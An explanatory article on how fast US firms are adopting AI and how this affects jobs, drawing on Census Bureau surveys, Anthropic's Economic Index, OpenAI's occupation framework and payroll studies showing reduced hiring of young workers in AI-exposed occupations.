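Language models can do some office work, and economists have tracked their spread closely since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of firms using AI has risen smoothly so far. The effect on jobs is harder to measure, and it appears mainly in how many young people firms hire.

### The share of firms using AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Two years later the share was about 9.6%, based on growth figures in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of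 the census data, covers responses since then.

| Two weeks ending | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 | 17.3% |
| January 11, 2026 | 18.2% |
| March 8, 2026 | 18.9% |
| May 3, 2026 | 19.5% |
| June 28, 2026 | 21.7% |
| August 23, 2026 | 23.2% |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| November 1, 2026 (after a change of wording) | 25.0% |

No two-week increase in adoption was larger than 1.1 percentage points. Growth sped up from about 0.5 points a month before mid-April to 0.9 afterwards, but growth also speeds up early in an S-curve. On the standard S-curve, the log-odds of adoption rise by the same amount every year. In the data, they rose by 0.51 a year under the old question and 0.50 under the new one. If that rate continued and nearly all firms eventually adopted AI, half would be using it by early 2029, and going from 10% to 90% would take almost nine years.

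Firms have predicted their AI use fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, reports that around the turn of the year 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. In late June, 21.7% were using it.

AI's capability grew much faster than its adoption between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026. At METR's latest doubling time, models' time horizon grew almost eightfold, while the share of firms using AI grew by 42%.

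In October 2026, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Firms of different sizes are adopting AI at different times, as cities did with dial telephones, which helps total adoption rise smoothly.

Changes to the survey can look like changes in adoption. The broader question raised the measured share from about 10% to 17% within weeks, so a chart that joined the two series would show a false jump. The share rose more for manufacturers (159%) than for professional services (47%), perhaps because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The new wording made little difference, with 24.6% of firms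 answering yes before the change and 24.2% just after.

Small changes in adoption figures can also mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at the largest firms seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. Measured with the broader question, use in the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

### Why surveys give such different levels

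Surveys from around the end of 2025 put AI adoption at between 12% and 78%, depending on what they counted. The second row comes from the Census Bureau paper and the others from Allen.

| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it for work every day in the last week | 12% |
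| Workforce at firms that use language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Workforce at firms that use any AI, according to executives | 78% |

Several of these numbers can describe the same situation. In a hypothetical economy, 95 small firms have 10 employees each and five large firms have 500 each. If 15 small firms and four large ones use AI, then 19% of firms use it, but those firms employ 62% of all workers. If half of their employees use AI, then 31% of all workers do.

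Differences of this kind seem to explain less than a quarter of the gap between the census and the survey of executives, though Allen thinks they probably explain much of it. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the census figure from 18% to 32%, still far below the executives' 78%. Executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. People answering the census may leave out minor uses, and about a tenth of them don't know.

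Most of this use is light. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

A yes-or-no question also can't show when firms cross the thresholds that matter most for jobs. A firm that drafts one email with AI counts the same as one that has stopped checking its AI-processed invoices, so the census figure would not change if thousands of firms stopped checking in the same month.

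### Which tasks people hand over

Anthropic's Economic Index studies how people use AI by matching conversations with Claude to tasks in the O*NET database. It separates *automation*, in which Claude does the task for the user, from *augmentation*, in which the two work on it together.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface, which lets them build Claude into their own software. The figure was about 50% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The difference makes sense because firms often build AI into their software to avoid having a person type each request.

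Augmentation's share of Claude.ai conversations hardly changed between November 2025 and February 2026, going from 52% to 53%, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Automation fell sharply in the API data, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

People are also using Claude for a wider range of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks accounted for 24% of Claude.ai use in November and 19% in February. This is consistent with AI use spreading gradually from task to task, but a task's share can fall even as its use grows. If total use doubled over those three months, use for the top ten tasks still grew by 58%.

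The index covers only one company's customers, who chose to use its product. *Navigating the research on AI’s impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026) warns against drawing conclusions about AI in general from such data. The conversations also don't show what users did with the answers. Anthropic started surveying users in April 2026 partly to find out how AI affects their work outside the chat, according to its *Economic Index June 2026 report*.

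### OpenAI's map of 921 occupations

In April 2026, OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond 2026), an analysis of the US labour market. It sorts 921 occupations with about 148 million jobs into four groups, based on how much of the work AI can do, whether the work still needs a person, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed.

Demand can reverse the effect on jobs. Suppose AI lets each worker produce 25% more, and prices fall by 20% as a result. The industry then needs 12% fewer workers if customers buy 10% more, but 4% more workers if customers buy 30% more.

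For each of the four groups, the table's third column shows the share of working time spent on tasks that language models could affect. The fourth shows the part of that time spent on tasks for which people already use ChatGPT about as much as expected, given how common the tasks are. This does not mean that ChatGPT does that share of the work.

| Group | Share of jobs | Time AI could affect | Time matched by ChatGPT use | Fourth column divided by third |
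|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

Richmond emphasises that people use ChatGPT about three times as much in high-risk jobs as in those facing less immediate pressure. The last column, which is not in the report, shows that people in every group use ChatGPT for roughly a quarter of what it could affect. A simpler explanation for the difference therefore seems to be that use rises in proportion to what AI can do, with no sudden increase in the most exposed jobs. However, four broad groups could hide a threshold in particular occupations.

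OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs. Its researchers co-wrote the paper behind the third column, and much of the analysis came from its model GPT-5.4, which assessed which jobs need a person and how demand responds to prices. Richmond acknowledges that the demand estimates are rough and that adoption may happen in "threshold-like or bundled ways rather than smoothly".

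Changes in unemployment don't yet match the groups. Between early 2024 and early 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.6 percentage points among people in the "less immediate change" group and by 0.3 points in each of the others.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month until June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could affect, and divides them into fifths.

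Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

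The next table compares each fifth with the least exposed one, using firms with records since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Occupations, by exposure to AI | Employment growth at ages 22–25, compared with the least exposed fifth (percentage points) | Adjusted for education |
|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | +3.9 | +6.5 |
| Middle fifth | −1.3 | +4.9 |
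| Fourth fifth | −14.5 | −6.5 |
| Most exposed fifth | −17.9 | −9.1 |

Critics of earlier versions of the study argued that higher interest rates could explain the decline, or that it started too early for AI to be the cause. The three researchers responded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). In the latest data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the result for the most exposed fifth only from −17.9 to −17.8 points. The timing is less clear, because exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging during the pandemic, although the gap had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022.

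Education is a more serious problem. Adjusting for it halves the estimate for the most exposed fifth, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves a decline of 8 points, which could be due to chance. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes education a less likely explanation. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

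### Looking for a threshold

The table seems to show a threshold. Employment growth drops by 13 points between the middle and fourth fifths, and no other step is larger than about 5 points. The drop is still 11 points after adjusting for education. Each estimate has a standard error of about 4 to 6 points, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

However, the fifths only rank occupations by exposure. Exposure itself may rise sharply between the middle and fourth fifths, for example if physical jobs give way to office jobs there, and then an effect proportional to exposure would also look like a step. The ratings also stay fixed while AI improves. A better test would follow each occupation over time and check whether hiring falls sharply when AI can do a certain share of its tasks.

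Other studies choose a cut-off in advance, so they can't test whether one exists. Edlich and Slok's Apollo paper, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), compared occupations above and below an exposure score of 0.5. It found slower wage growth above that score but no detectable effect on employment. If the true effect grew steadily with exposure, occupations above 0.5 would still do worse on average than those below it. Richmond sets a cut-off at about 15 hours of highly AI-suited work in a 40-hour week, without evidence that anything changes there.

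How people use AI may matter more for employment than how much of a job it can affect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the payroll data with the Economic Index and found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly use it for augmentation. An occupation could therefore lose workers suddenly if firms switched from augmentation to automation, even if the share of tasks AI could do had not changed.

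### Less hiring and few layoffs

The gap for young workers comes from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young people left their jobs fell after 2022, and by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

A sudden cut in hiring can produce a gradual fall in employment, much as the number of farm horses fell gradually after breeders cut back. Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, the fall should end after about four years, because by then nearly all workers in that age group will have been hired after the cut.

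The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This steady growth could reflect either one sudden cut in hiring or many small ones. If the gap keeps widening for several more years, a single cut soon after ChatGPT's release can't fully explain it.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs across all ages, 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had kept growing at its 2005–2019 rate (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

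The estimate of 1.5 million depends heavily on the earlier trend. If growth after 2019 would have been 0.2 percentage points a year slower without AI, the gap shrinks by almost a third. The researchers also say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. RAISE US works to help people adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

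Employers give a similar account of hiring and layoffs. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they described few layoffs but reduced hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring. In the census survey, however, 95.7% of firms said in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

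Reduced hiring still harms the people who would have got the jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors, much as some teenagers took restaurant jobs when their city no longer needed telephone operators.

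### Why adoption may lag and then speed up

Radiology jobs have lasted longer than a forecast of AI's capabilities suggested. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The United States now has more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet hospitals can't find enough radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent and take responsibility for the report.

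Firms also have practical reasons to wait. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) mentions redesigning workflows, connecting AI to existing systems, and managing errors and legal risks. These obstacles can delay adoption for years, but many of them block it only until a specific condition is met. For example, if an insurer that refuses to cover unsupervised AI changes its policy, all its customers can switch at once.

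Competition can make firms adopt AI together. In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, the first would save $100,000 a year by switching to AI, the second $90,000, and so on down to $10,000 for the tenth. Each firm that switches cuts its prices, which costs every firm that hasn't switched another $10,000 a year. If switching costs $101,000 a year, no firm does it. At $100,000, the first firm switches, which gives the second a reason to follow, then the third, until all ten have switched. Without the price cuts, only the first firm would switch at $100,000, and the last would wait until the cost fell to $10,000.

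Recessions may have a similar effect. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that since the mid-1980s the US had lost routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, almost entirely during downturns. One possible reason is that firms lose fewer sales if they reorganise when business is slow. Firms might therefore improve their technology steadily for years but cut the jobs it replaces within a few months.

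Other economists have questioned this explanation. Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan (2015) found that middle-skill jobs have long been more sensitive to recessions than other jobs, partly because many are in volatile industries such as construction and manufacturing. Some of the losses would therefore have happened without new technology. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017) studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries and found that employment did not recover more slowly in recent decades, even in industries with many routine tasks. They concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States.

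The timing of job losses from AI could therefore depend on the economy as well as on the software. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by only 0.7% over three years. If they are postponing larger cuts until business slows, even an accurate measure of how many firms use AI would do little to predict when those cuts will come.
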